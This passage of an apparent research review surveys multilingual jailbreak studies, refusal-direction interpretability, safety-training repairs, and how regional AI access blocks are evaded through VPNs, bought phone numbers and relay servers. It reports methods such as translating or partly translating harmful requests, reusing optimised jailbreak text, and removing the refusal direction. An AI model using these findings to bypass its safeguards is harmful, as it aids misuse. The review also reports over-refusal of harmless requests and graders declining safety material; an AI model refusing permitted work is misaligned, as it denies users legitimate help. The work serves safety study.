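Marx and Dunaiski attribute the gains in Xhosa and Zulu to better translation, but most of the gain could come from having a person who adapts to the answers, because success rose even more in English, where nothing was translated. Skill certainly varied, with individual Zulu speakers getting harmful answers in 29% to 79% of their conversations.

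Translation errors do, however, make a model look safer than it is against somebody who speaks the language. The machine-translated conversations in Xhosa and Zulu produced more irrelevant answers than the others, and attacks succeeded least often in the languages with the worst translations. Kanepajs and colleagues had also found that some requests became harmless when translated into Latvian. These errors matter less for judging the risk from an unskilled attacker, who would depend on the same translation program as the researchers.

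### How the choice of grader changes the result

Studies disagree partly because they count different things as a successful attack. *Minionese* (2026), a study of Llama, Qwen and Aya models, counts every answer that its grading software does not classify as a refusal. Applied to Dahir's results, this rule would give Llama 3.1 8B an attack success rate of 93% in Somali. Dahir counted only answers that gave some of the harmful help requested, and got 12%. The higher figure measures how often the safety training failed to produce a refusal, while the lower one is closer to the risk of misuse.

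Most researchers now use a language model to grade responses, and it may be least reliable in the languages where they most need it. Atil and colleagues checked GPT-4o's grades against native speakers in nine of their ten languages and found reasonable agreement. They had not found a Swahili speaker, so the high Swahili rates for some models are less certain than those for the other languages.

Safety training can also interfere with grading. Lee and colleagues tested 24 set-ups as graders. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed most closely with human experts, but it declined to grade more than a fifth of the material, so Lee and colleagues used a panel of three other models instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to grade 34 of Dahir's 800 answers, and Dahir graded those by hand.

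A low attack success rate also means little if the model refuses everything. *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore pairs each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, refused 32% to 45% of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B was among the few models that combined a low attack success rate on HarmBench with few unnecessary refusals.

Developers could help settle these disagreements by publishing results for each language, since they can test their newest models with many more requests. Figures that combine languages, such as the one in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, do not help settle them.

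### Training in one language and testing in others

All these studies test finished models, whose developers rarely disclose how much of the safety training was in each language. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. The researchers gave safety training to 11 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each in a different language, and measured the attack success rate against each copy in all 11 languages.

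Training only in English gave the lowest rates across languages, and training only in French also did well. Each version was relatively safe in the language it was trained in. Safety also carried over well between closely related languages: Polish and Czech had similar rates under the same training, as did Portuguese and Spanish. Versions trained in other languages tended to do worst in the languages with little text.

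Safety training in one language holds in others to a considerable extent, and English is a good choice for a developer that can train in only one. Training on several languages without English also gave stable results, so English was not essential.

After English-only training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was less safe in low-resource languages than the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model may have understood more of the requests, as Qwen3 did in Pidgin, but the experiment didn't test this.

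### What a gate would stop in newer models

For plain requests to the best commercial models, restricting the interface language would now prevent very little misuse, because there is almost no gap between languages left for an attacker to exploit. Atil and colleagues' results are much less reassuring for jailbreaks than for plain requests.

A jailbreak text optimised for GPT-4o got no harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4 in English on HarmBench, but it succeeded on 47.5% of requests in Swahili, 45% in Chinese and 44% in Turkish. On AdvBench, its success rate was 0.2% in English and between 50% and 52% in the other three languages. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests in English and 82% in Bengali. A developer who tested only plain requests, without the jailbreak text, would have missed these differences.

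Allowing only English would have blocked nearly all of these successful attacks on Sonnet 4. Allowing all high-resource languages would not have, because Chinese was among the languages in which the safeguards did worst. In 2023, by contrast, the risk was concentrated in low-resource languages, which a developer could have blocked without turning away Chinese speakers.

Other jailbreaks work about as well or better in English. Atil and colleagues also rewrote requests as logical formulas, which succeeded against GPT-4o on 61% of HarmBench requests in English and 62% in Swahili. In Marx and Dunaiski's machine-translated conversations, English had the highest average success rate of the five languages. English had an advantage because the original conversations had already worked in English, but an attacker could start from the same ones.

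On this evidence, a language restriction would have to allow only English to make a large difference, and then only against certain jailbreaks on certain models. The developer would lose every customer who writes in Chinese, Turkish or Spanish, and an attacker willing to hold a longer conversation in English could continue as before.

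## Why safety training carries over to some languages and not others

Safety training done mostly in English also teaches models to refuse in French and Italian, but in many smaller models it has much less effect in Yoruba. Research on the inner workings of open-weight models offers a partial explanation. These models seem to use much the same internal signal to refuse in every language, but harmful requests in some languages do not trigger it strongly enough.

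### A direction for refusal

A language model splits a request into tokens and represents each one as a list of several thousand numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding text. By the later layers, the numbers for the final tokens reflect the request's meaning as well as its words. The model uses them to calculate how its answer should begin.

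A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of several thousand marks a point in a space with that many dimensions. Harmful requests tend to end up in one part of this space and harmless requests in another. Researchers find the direction from one group to the other by subtracting the averages:

*r* = *μ*(harmful) − *μ*(harmless)

Here *μ*(harmful) is the average list of the model's internal numbers for a set of harmful requests, at one layer and one token position, and *μ*(harmless) is the same average for harmless requests. Researchers call *r* the refusal direction if changing the model's numbers along *r* changes whether the model refuses.

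Suppose each list had only two numbers. If the average harmless request in English were at (1, 2) and the average harmful one at (5, 5), the refusal direction would be (4, 3), which has a length of 5. A request at (*x*, *y*) then lies 0.8*x* + 0.6*y* along that direction. Call this its refusal score, and suppose that the model refuses any request that scores above 4.5. Safeguards could then fail in two other languages for different reasons:

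| Language | Average harmless request | Average harmful request | Difference | Score, harmless | Score, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 2) | (5, 5) | (4, 3) | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Language A | (0, 3) | (2, 4.5) | (2, 1.5) | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Language B | (0, 3) | (−3, 7) | (−3, 4) | 1.8 | 1.8 |

In language A, harmful requests differ from harmless ones in the same direction as in English, but only half as much, so the average harmful request falls just short of a refusal. In language B, the two groups are as far apart as in English, but the difference between them is at a right angle to the refusal direction, so it has no effect on the score.

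### The English direction works in other languages

By 2024, researchers had shown that, in English, removing the refusal direction from a model's internal numbers largely stops it from refusing, and adding the direction makes it refuse even harmless requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds across languages. They translated English requests into 13 other languages, calculated the direction from English alone, and removed it while several open-weight models responded to 572 harmful requests in each language.

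The models answered many more of the harmful requests in every language. Gemma 2 9B, for example, went from answering 57% of the Yoruba requests to 87%. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well as the English one. Adding the English direction had the opposite effect, reducing Gemma's rate to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

The directions calculated from different languages were also nearly parallel, which makes it harder to explain why Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, as in language A. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are compact and far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. Llama's score was 0.50 in English, 0.24 in Thai, 0.23 in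 Chinese and 0.22 in German. Requests that got past the safeguards lay between the two groups.

Yoruba doesn't fit this explanation well. Its silhouette score in Llama was 0.32, which is better than German's, yet Llama answered only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in Yoruba form a compact group, which raises the score even though that group is too close to the group of harmless requests. They may be right, but then developers can't use the silhouette score to identify which languages are unsafe.

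The title also limits "universal" to safety-aligned languages, which the paper defines as those in which a model already refuses reliably. When the researchers calculated a direction for each language, they left out harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. Directions based only on requests that already produce a refusal signal are more likely to be similar.

### Where the signal gets lost

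*Minionese*, published in July 2026, examines safeguard failures in a wider set of 18 languages, grouped into four tiers from English and Chinese down to Yoruba and Guarani. Each of its 385 harmful requests has a harmless counterpart with the same structure, so a model can't tell the two apart by their form. The study alters every pair in four ways: full translation, translation of only the words that make the request harmful, a change of script, and repeated translation back and forth.

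The study treats recognising harm and refusing as separate steps. It first tests whether a simple classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's internal numbers. It then tests whether those numbers move far enough along the English refusal direction.

In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), the classifier did well, but the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak to trigger refusal, so the models answered requests they had represented as harmful. In the fourth tier, the classifier was less accurate, and for Yoruba and Zulu it did little better than chance in the later layers. The refusal mechanism was intact in these languages too, but it received almost no signal that a request was harmful.

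The directions that separated harmful from harmless requests also differed more between languages than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. They were 40 to 65 degrees from the English ones even in the best-resourced languages, and 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest tier, close to the right angle of language B. *Minionese* still confirms that the main refusal direction carries over to other languages on average. Along that direction, Qwen2.5 separated harmful from harmless requests by 9.7 units in English and an average of 5.3 in the other languages. In the lowest tier, the separation was close to zero in all three models tested.

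Partly translated requests are the hardest for a language gate to handle. Aya, one of the three models, complied with 62% of them in both Yoruba and Zulu, and they worked to some extent in every tier. These requests are still mostly in English, so an English-only gate would probably let many through. *Minionese* suggests that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies a request's language. This is still a conjecture, because the study's charts of internal separation cover only full translation.

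Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic about how much carries over. They measured how much of the English refusal direction harmful requests retain in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

retained share = (*r*(English) · *r*(other language)) ÷ (*r*(English) · *r*(English))

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the example, the formula gives (4 × 2 + 3 × 1.5) ÷ 25, or 50%, for language A and zero for language B.

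In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, the retained share was below 10% for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. It was negative for six of them, which means harmful requests moved slightly away from refusal. Native speakers also rewrote the translated requests to suit local culture, but these versions differed from the harmless requests in almost the same direction as the literal translations did. Unfamiliar cultural references therefore can't be the main reason for the lost signal.

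### How far the studies conflict

All three studies suggest that safeguards fail in low-resource languages because harmful requests don't activate the refusal mechanism strongly enough, even though the mechanism can work in those languages.

The first and third papers can both be right, although their titles seem to contradict each other, because they tested different things. Wang and colleagues found that shifting a model's internal activations along the refusal direction changed its behaviour. Oppong and colleagues tested whether harmful requests cause that shift on their own. Researchers can therefore change the model's behaviour in Yoruba by shifting its activations, even if harmful requests in Yoruba rarely do so.

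The 10% figure is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Oppong and colleagues did not measure the retained share in any language other than English where safeguards are known to work. They argue that no suitable moderately resourced language exists for models of this size. French might have been informative, since Llama 3.1 8B answered only 2.3% of harmful requests in French in the earlier study. If French retained 80%, the results for African languages would be alarming, but if it retained only 15%, the measure would be a poor indicator of safety. The choice of layer may also matter, because their main results come from layer 16 and the directions in Llama agreed most closely around layer 12.

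The results for Swahili conflict. *Minionese* found almost no separation along the main refusal direction in Swahili in any of its models, including Llama, and describes Swahili as an outlier for its tier. Oppong and colleagues found that Swahili in Llama retained 27% of the English direction, by far the highest share in their study. The studies used different requests and defined the direction differently. One compared English requests that a model refused with those it answered, and the other compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Either difference could explain the conflict, and settling it would require both measurements on the same model with the same requests.

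The evidence from Wang and colleagues is stronger in one respect, because they intervened in the models, while Oppong and colleagues describe their own evidence as correlational. All of it comes from open-weight models, mostly with seven to nine billion parameters. The leading closed models have almost no safety gap, but nobody outside the companies can examine their internal numbers to tell whether this is because their signals are stronger or because their developers trained them in more languages.

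### When ability spreads further than safety

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this kind of failure "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken* (2023). Pre-training covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so a model learns to follow some kinds of request that its safety training never included. Their main example was text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but the same reasoning applies to languages.

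The danger in a given language may rise before it falls as a model learns that language. A model that can't read Igbo can't help with requests in Igbo, harmful or not. Once it has learned enough Igbo from the web to follow a request, it may answer harmful ones because nothing has taught it to refuse them. The danger falls only when refusals carry over too. In Anyanwu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 understood few requests in Yoruba but answered many harmful ones in Nigerian Pidgin, so it seemed to be at different stages in the two languages.

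The first careful attempt to remedy this by doing safety training in more languages had discouraging results. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) started with a version of Llama 2 7B that had no safety training. They translated English training data into several languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu, and trained the model on all the languages together. They trained it first on examples of good answers and then with a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce better ones.

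| Stage | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| After training on examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| After further training with the reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |

High- and low-resource languages had hardly any safety gap before the training. The gap appeared because the training worked much better in high-resource languages, even though the data covered all the languages evenly. (The paper's text reports low-resource improvements of under seven points and zero, but its tables imply 9.8 and 2.4.) Training on a low-resource language alone did not help either.

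Shen and colleagues concluded that the problem probably starts in pre-training, where the model sees too little text in low-resource languages. Their direct test of this idea is weak. When they repeated the training on a version of Llama 2 that had seen more multilingual text, harmful answers fell by another 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed the same.

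Their reward model's poor accuracy in low-resource languages may be a simpler reason for part of the failure. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would score 50%. Training with this reward model could hardly have made the main model much safer in a low-resource language such as Hausa.

### Using the model as its own teacher

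Later work shows that safety training can carry over to low-resource languages after all, at least in newer models. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own behaviour in English to train it in other languages. The method runs two copies of the model, a "student" and a "teacher". The student receives a harmful request only in Bengali, for example, while the teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training then adjusts the student so that its next-token probabilities match the teacher's.

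This method needs translated requests but no model answers in any language, which are expensive to produce and often poor in low-resource languages. It also gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

weight = teacher's certainty × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

If the teacher has a certainty of 0.9 about a token that begins a refusal, and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. A filler word they agree on might get a weight of 0.04. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that determine whether the model refuses.

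Qin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and tested it on MultiJail's ten languages. Their attack success rate counts unusable answers as well as harmful ones:

| Llama 3 8B | Attack success, ten-language average | Attack success, Swahili | Multilingual exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 69.5% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training on safe answers | 8.5% | 50.8% | 17.7% |
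| Adding the refusal direction | 22.4% | 67.3% | 44.0% |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 4.1% | 48.2% |

Ordinary multilingual training cut attack success by more than half, a much larger proportional drop than in Shen and colleagues' experiment, but it ruined the model's general ability. The model scored 17.7% on a four-choice exam, where guessing would give 25%. Self-distillation worked better and left the exam score unchanged. It also worked in Swahili, which was not a training language. Llama must already have known enough Swahili to recognise most of these harmful requests, so a shortage of Swahili pre-training text can't fully explain why it had answered them.

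Swahili results were different in Qwen3 8B, where self-distillation reduced the rate only from 94.9% to 67.6%. However, just 6.7% of the answers were harmful. Another 61.0% were unusable because the model writes Swahili badly, which more safety training can't fix. The model would need to learn the language better, and then its refusals would need retesting.

The third row of the table shows that adding the refusal direction made no improvement in this test, although Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated harmful answers in most languages that way. Qin and colleagues argue that methods of this kind carry over poorly from one set of requests to another.

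### Training against internal attacks

In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained the older Llama 2 7B to refuse harmful requests while a second process disturbed its internal numbers in whatever way made a harmful answer most likely. This was meant to protect the model against more than the particular jailbreaks in its training data. They did this in six languages in turn, and followed each round with training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

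The paper reports that the method cut attack success by 75%. Its table supports this figure only for the version that used English conversations, and only as an average over all nine languages tested, where the rate fell from 4.1% to 1.0%. Over the six training languages alone, the rate fell by about 67%. Both reductions are small in absolute terms because the model already refused most of these direct requests.

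The rates for Swahili and Amharic are especially doubtful, since Dunca and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader is not accurate in either language. They report that the original model's attack success rate was 0.5% in Swahili, a tenth of its English rate. Qin and colleagues got 32% in Swahili for the same model, using different requests and a different grader, though their figure includes unusable answers.

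When Dunca and colleagues used this technique only in English, attack success rose in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and the nine-language average fell only to 3.6%. The multilingual version also reduced attack success in Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese, which were not used in its training, at least when the conversations were in English. With machine-translated conversations, the Mandarin rate rose slightly, possibly because many of the translations were nonsense.

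### Changing a few shared neurons

In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that respond to harmful requests in every language. For each of six languages, they picked the 5,000 neurons (their term for the model's internal outputs) that best distinguished harmful from harmless requests. The neurons on all six lists, which they call the safety kernel, made up 0.12% of those analysed in Qwen3 8B and 0.15% in Llama 3.1 8B.

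Switching off this small set of neurons raised Llama's average attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.6%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons hardly changed it. So the models have some safety mechanisms that several languages share, though none of the six languages studied was from Africa.

Xie and colleagues then gave the models more safety training that changed only the outputs in the kernel. Across English, Chinese, Korean and Bengali, Llama's attack success rate on MultiJail fell from 29.4% to 4.4%, although 11.4% of the Bengali requests still succeeded. In five languages not used to find the kernel, including Javanese and Russian, Llama's rate fell from 18.7% to 4.8%. Qwen3 improved less in those five languages, from 14.4% to 9.0%.

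Training only the shared neurons, or kernel, mainly protects the model's other abilities. Training the whole model made Llama slightly safer than training the kernel did, but lowered its score on multilingual mathematics from 47% to 38%. Training the kernel lowered it only to 46%. Choosing the same number of neurons from English alone gave an average attack success rate of 6.8%, compared with 5.3% for the kernel, so looking across languages helped slightly.

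### Refusals of harmless requests

These repairs could also make a model refuse more harmless requests, but *MULBERE* and *Safety Kernel* report no test for this. Qin and colleagues mention evaluations on harmless requests but give no refusal rates. All three check general ability, which would reveal a refusal to do arithmetic but not a refusal to tell a Bengali nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller.

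The risk is probably greatest for the kernel method, because its training data pairs harmful requests with safe responses and includes no harmless requests for the model to answer. If a repair makes a model refuse more harmless requests in Swahili, the developer will have replaced one disadvantage for Swahili speakers with another, which is a milder form of the language restriction.

### When a language limit is still useful

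Restricting the languages a system accepts is useful only while the model is less safe in the excluded languages than in the accepted ones. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the original Llama 3 8B had an attack success rate of 69.5% in Swahili and 2.5% in English. Forcing an attacker to use English instead of Swahili would have cut the success rate of plain requests by 67 percentage points. After self-distillation, the rates were 4.1% and 0.6%, so the same restriction would cut it by only 3.5 points while excluding just as many Swahili speakers.

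Repairs can also be quick. Half an hour of self-distillation on a single graphics processor brought Llama's ten-language average down to 2.7%. A commercial model is far larger and needs more testing, but a developer that finds a gap in a hosted model could reasonably block the language for a few weeks while fixing it. A permanent block would be much harder to justify. Blocking a language in an open-weight model would achieve little, because anyone who can run the model can remove its refusals without translating anything.

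Researchers mostly tested these repairs on plain harmful requests, so the repairs may not close the gaps that Atil and colleagues found with jailbreak text. A developer should test both kinds of prompt before it lifts a block, and repeat the tests for each new model, because a model that has only recently become able to read Twi may not yet refuse harmful requests in it.

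## Do regional blocks keep out the people they target?

A regional block applies whatever language a person writes in. In 2025 Anthropic offered its help pages in Russian and Simplified Chinese, although it doesn't allow the use of Claude in Russia or China. Those pages can still serve the millions of people who read these languages elsewhere. To enforce the block, the provider has to find out where a customer is or who controls the customer's company, and a request to a chatbot usually reveals neither.

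The evidence suggests that regional blocks have not kept out ordinary people who badly wanted access. There is much less evidence about the main targets, which are intelligence services, propagandists and rival AI companies, because hardly anyone outside the providers can see what these groups do.

### How a provider enforces a block

Providers use five main checks, each of which establishes something slightly different:

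| Check | What it establishes | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Where the connection appears to start | A proxy or virtual private network (VPN) can route the connection through another country |
| Phone number | That the user has a number in a permitted country | People sell such numbers |
| Payment | The country of the billing address | A reseller can pay instead |
| Company ownership | Who controls the customer | Owners can hide behind other companies |
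| Photo identification | Who opened the account | Somebody else may be using it |

To open an account with early versions of ChatGPT, people needed a network address and a phone number in a permitted country. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that both were soon on sale. Anthropic's help pages advise customers to make sure that a failed card's billing address matches the country of origin. A reseller gets around this check by paying Anthropic with an acceptable card and charging customers another way. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) lists cryptocurrency among the things that make this trade possible, but Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and so has a reason to stress its role.

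Ownership and identity checks are harder to cheat than phone number checks, but they mostly verify who signed up, and someone else may be using the account six months later.

Providers have added these checks gradually. OpenAI excluded China from the start but kept detecting API traffic from there. On July 9, 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT's launch, it took further steps to block users in unsupported places. Anthropic added its ownership rule in September 2025. By the autumn of 2026, it was also asking some users for identification. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that use from an unsupported region can lead to such a check.

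On November 11, 2026, several Russian outlets reported that Anthropic was about to tighten its rules again. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* ("Anthropic has tightened the rules on access to Claude for companies from Russia", 2026) reported that from the next day, organisations under Russian control would lose access to the website, the API and the versions of Claude sold through cloud platforms.

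Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical, so the rule was not new. Anthropic had announced the update a month earlier in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which described most of the changes as clarifications. By Meduza's account, the Supported Regions Policy in force since November 12 excludes anyone physically in an unlisted country. It also excludes companies registered in such a country, along with their staff abroad, and keeps the 2025 ownership rule for companies controlled by owners from those countries.

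November 12 therefore changed little for Russian companies, except perhaps how many of them knew about the rule.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Providers don't publish how many people get past their blocks, so researchers have had to look for traces of use. Scientific papers are convenient for this because their text is published and their authors state where they work.

Bao and colleagues collected about 234,000 preprints (papers posted online, typically before journal review) from biology and medicine, and a sample of about 106,000 from fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, including "delve" and "intricate". To use this pattern, the researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts from before its release, then trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions.

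The classifier combined four standard methods and labelled an abstract as ChatGPT-assisted if their average probability was above 50%. On abstracts not used in training, it was right about 97% of the time in biology and medicine and 94% in the other fields. The researchers also tested it on 70 journal papers whose authors had declared AI help, mixed with older papers from the same journals. It was right 99% of the time, compared with 62% for GPTZero, a commercial detector.

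A classifier that mislabeled non-native speakers' English as ChatGPT's could make use in China look high when it wasn't. Bao and colleagues checked for this by running their classifier on preprints from before ChatGPT existed, where nearly every detection must be false. In biology and medicine, it flagged 2.4% of preprints from the restricted countries and 2.0% from the others, so this bias can't explain much.

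By August 2023, the classifier found signs of ChatGPT in about 12.6% of all preprints. The share was 11.1% in countries where OpenAI offered the service and 22.3% in China, where it didn't. For the statistical comparison, Bao and colleagues counted a preprint as coming from a restricted country only if all its authors worked in such countries, so no co-author elsewhere could have polished the text with ChatGPT legally. China itself also restricted ChatGPT, so many of these scientists got past both OpenAI's restrictions and China's.

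### What "7.7% higher" means

According to the paper's abstract, use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries. Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, reproduces the abstract of the journal version, which has the same wording. The figure could mean 7.7 percentage points, or 7.7% of the rate in the other countries, a trivial difference of less than one percentage point.

It must mean percentage points. Over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China. With 22.3% use in China, the rate for the whole group in August 2023 could not have been lower than

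0.80 × 22.3% = 17.8%,

even if nobody in Russia, Iran or the other restricted countries had touched ChatGPT. A relative increase of 7.7% on 11.1% gives only 11.9%. Adding 7.7 points gives 18.8%, which is consistent with the Chinese figure.

The statistical estimates also come out in points. They compare restricted with permitted countries while allowing for the month and the field of research:

| Preprints compared | Difference, first ten weeks | Difference, to March 2024 |
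|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 points | +7.9 points |
| Other fields | −2.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Selected Asian countries, all fields | −0.7 points | +2.2 points |

The first ten weeks ended on February 5, 2023, just before Google announced Bard. ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot until then, so any AI help almost certainly came from it. None of the differences in the column for those weeks is statistically significant, but all three in the last column are. The later gap appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023, so a Chinese substitute didn't cause it.

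The paper's appendix has one result that seems to favour the block. When preprints are assigned to the country of their first or last author, early use in the "other fields" was 2.5 or 2.9 points lower in restricted countries, and both differences are statistically significant. The block may have slowed people down for a few weeks. But among preprints in those fields that predate ChatGPT, the classifier wrongly flagged 4.5% from permitted countries and 2.8% from restricted ones. About 1.7 points of the early difference is probably this error, which leaves a very small difference of about 1 point.

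### Would use have been higher without the block?

High use in China doesn't prove that the block had no effect. Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT so much that use would have reached 35% without the block.

Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Scientists in all these countries publish in a language very different from their own, so they should need about the same amount of help. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries (last row of the table).

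This test was sensible but limited. The gap was much smaller than the 7.9 points in biology and medicine, so the need for help with English probably explains much of that larger gap. Demand could also differ between China and South Korea for other reasons, for instance if Chinese universities press their staff harder to publish abroad. Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction "has proven ineffective in science". Their data support a weaker claim, that the restriction failed to keep use low, but don't show how much higher use might have been without it.

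The researchers also note that they measured polished abstracts, so they would have missed scientists in permitted countries who used ChatGPT for coding or reading but wrote their own abstracts. They acknowledge that scientists may be better than most people at finding workarounds, or more eager to find them. The benefit of getting around the block seems to have been modest. In biology and medicine, ChatGPT-assisted preprints ranked about two percentiles higher in views and downloads, with no clear gain in citations.

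The study also concerns GPT-3.5, an early and fairly weak model, and its data end four months before OpenAI's crackdown of July 2024, with photo identification coming later still. It does not measure misuse. OpenAI was not trying to keep out a biologist in Wuhan who wants smoother English, though someone who meant harm could have bought a phone number from the same seller.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

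Italy's data protection authority created a more sudden test when it blocked ChatGPT around the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns. It lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to those concerns.

Two economists at Monash University, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, used the ban to measure how ChatGPT affects software developers. In their first paper, from April 2023, they found that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That pattern would be consistent with people needing two days to find a way around the ban.

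The revised study doesn't support that story. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, state that it supersedes the earlier version. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after it, leaving out the Easter holiday. The calculation subtracts whatever changed everywhere from what changed in Italy:

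effect of the ban = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less of some routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day in the first two working days, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky think these developers had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they were not well equipped to spot.

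They report only "tentative evidence" that Italians turned to VPNs and encrypted routing to evade the ban. Guides to getting around it appeared online almost immediately, but we can't tell from that how many people followed them.

The change among beginners suggests that the ban kept some of them off ChatGPT, at least for a day or two. The effect may have faded because they found a way back in or because they got used to working without it, and we can't tell which from GitHub's records. Developers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. The paper lists Google's Bard as another alternative, but Google did not offer Bard in Italy until July.

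The Italian ban was also mild, which may limit its use as evidence about blocks on China or Russia. It was brief, it was meant to protect Italians, and most of the people it affected had no strong reason to defy it.

### From borrowed phone numbers to a relay industry

In 2023 there was already a small trade in the workarounds that Bao and colleagues describe. People bought accounts, phone numbers and network addresses, and a few entrepreneurs ran proxy servers. By 2026 relays had turned this small trade into an industry. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sold Chinese customers access to Claude and other models.

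*80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the internet security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000. The relays in the first count were spread over 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A provider that blocked only one or two hosting companies would therefore miss most of them.

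All but 58 of those first relays ran one of two programs by the same developer, who publishes them free on GitHub. The newer program, sub2api, manages customer accounts, bills each customer separately, and can convert an ordinary subscription into API access. Its page lists 26 commercial sponsors, including 15 that sell access to models through relays, seven that sell proxies using home internet connections, and two that sell accounts.

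The number of users can't be inferred from the 80,000 relays, much less the number of misusers, because one relay may serve three friends and another a whole company. Team Cymru examined a cluster of 304 relays in the United States and saw connections from over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay, but a single address can also represent one person or an entire office.

The users of that cluster uploaded about 14 terabytes in eight days, or roughly 3.5 gigabytes per address. People don't type that much, so most of it probably came from software, such as coding tools that send a project's files with each request.

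Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded 81 gigabytes and received 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, and Team Cymru's engineer Scott Fisher considers distillation one of the most consequential abuses of relays. The ratio is weak evidence of distillation, because a company copying a model wants long answers, and a programmer who sends a large file and gets back a small correction would produce about the same imbalance. Team Cymru couldn't see the requests or answers and doesn't claim to know what they were.

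### Cheaper than the official price

Forbidden access can sell at a large discount rather than a premium. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 relays and found that the cheapest charged 97.8% less than the official price for a typical item. The tenth cheapest charged 94.1% less.

In one package, 425 yuan bought an amount of use that would have cost $3,333 from Anthropic. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the customer paid $61, or less than two cents for each dollar's worth. (Lenhard gives the rate as "$0.13 of usage per $1 spent", which seems to mix up the currencies, since 425 divided by 3,333 is the price in yuan of a dollar's worth of use.)

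Relays can charge so little partly because their operators don't pay full price. According to Team Cymru, the people who supply them with accounts exploit promotional offers and may also steal login details. Sharing a flat monthly subscription among many users is also much cheaper than paying for each request.

A Chinese student may therefore pay far less for Claude than a legitimate customer in the United States. The block still burdens the student in other ways. For example, the student has to trust whoever runs the relay, since that person can read everything that passes through it. sub2api even includes a feature for auditing customers' requests. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security cautioned developers about relays in June 2026, amid fears of privacy breaches and illicit trading in data.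 American AI companies also seem to want Chinese developers to avoid relays, though for different reasons.

### What a relay hides from the provider

A relay does more than defeat the block, because hiding who its customers are also makes them harder to monitor.

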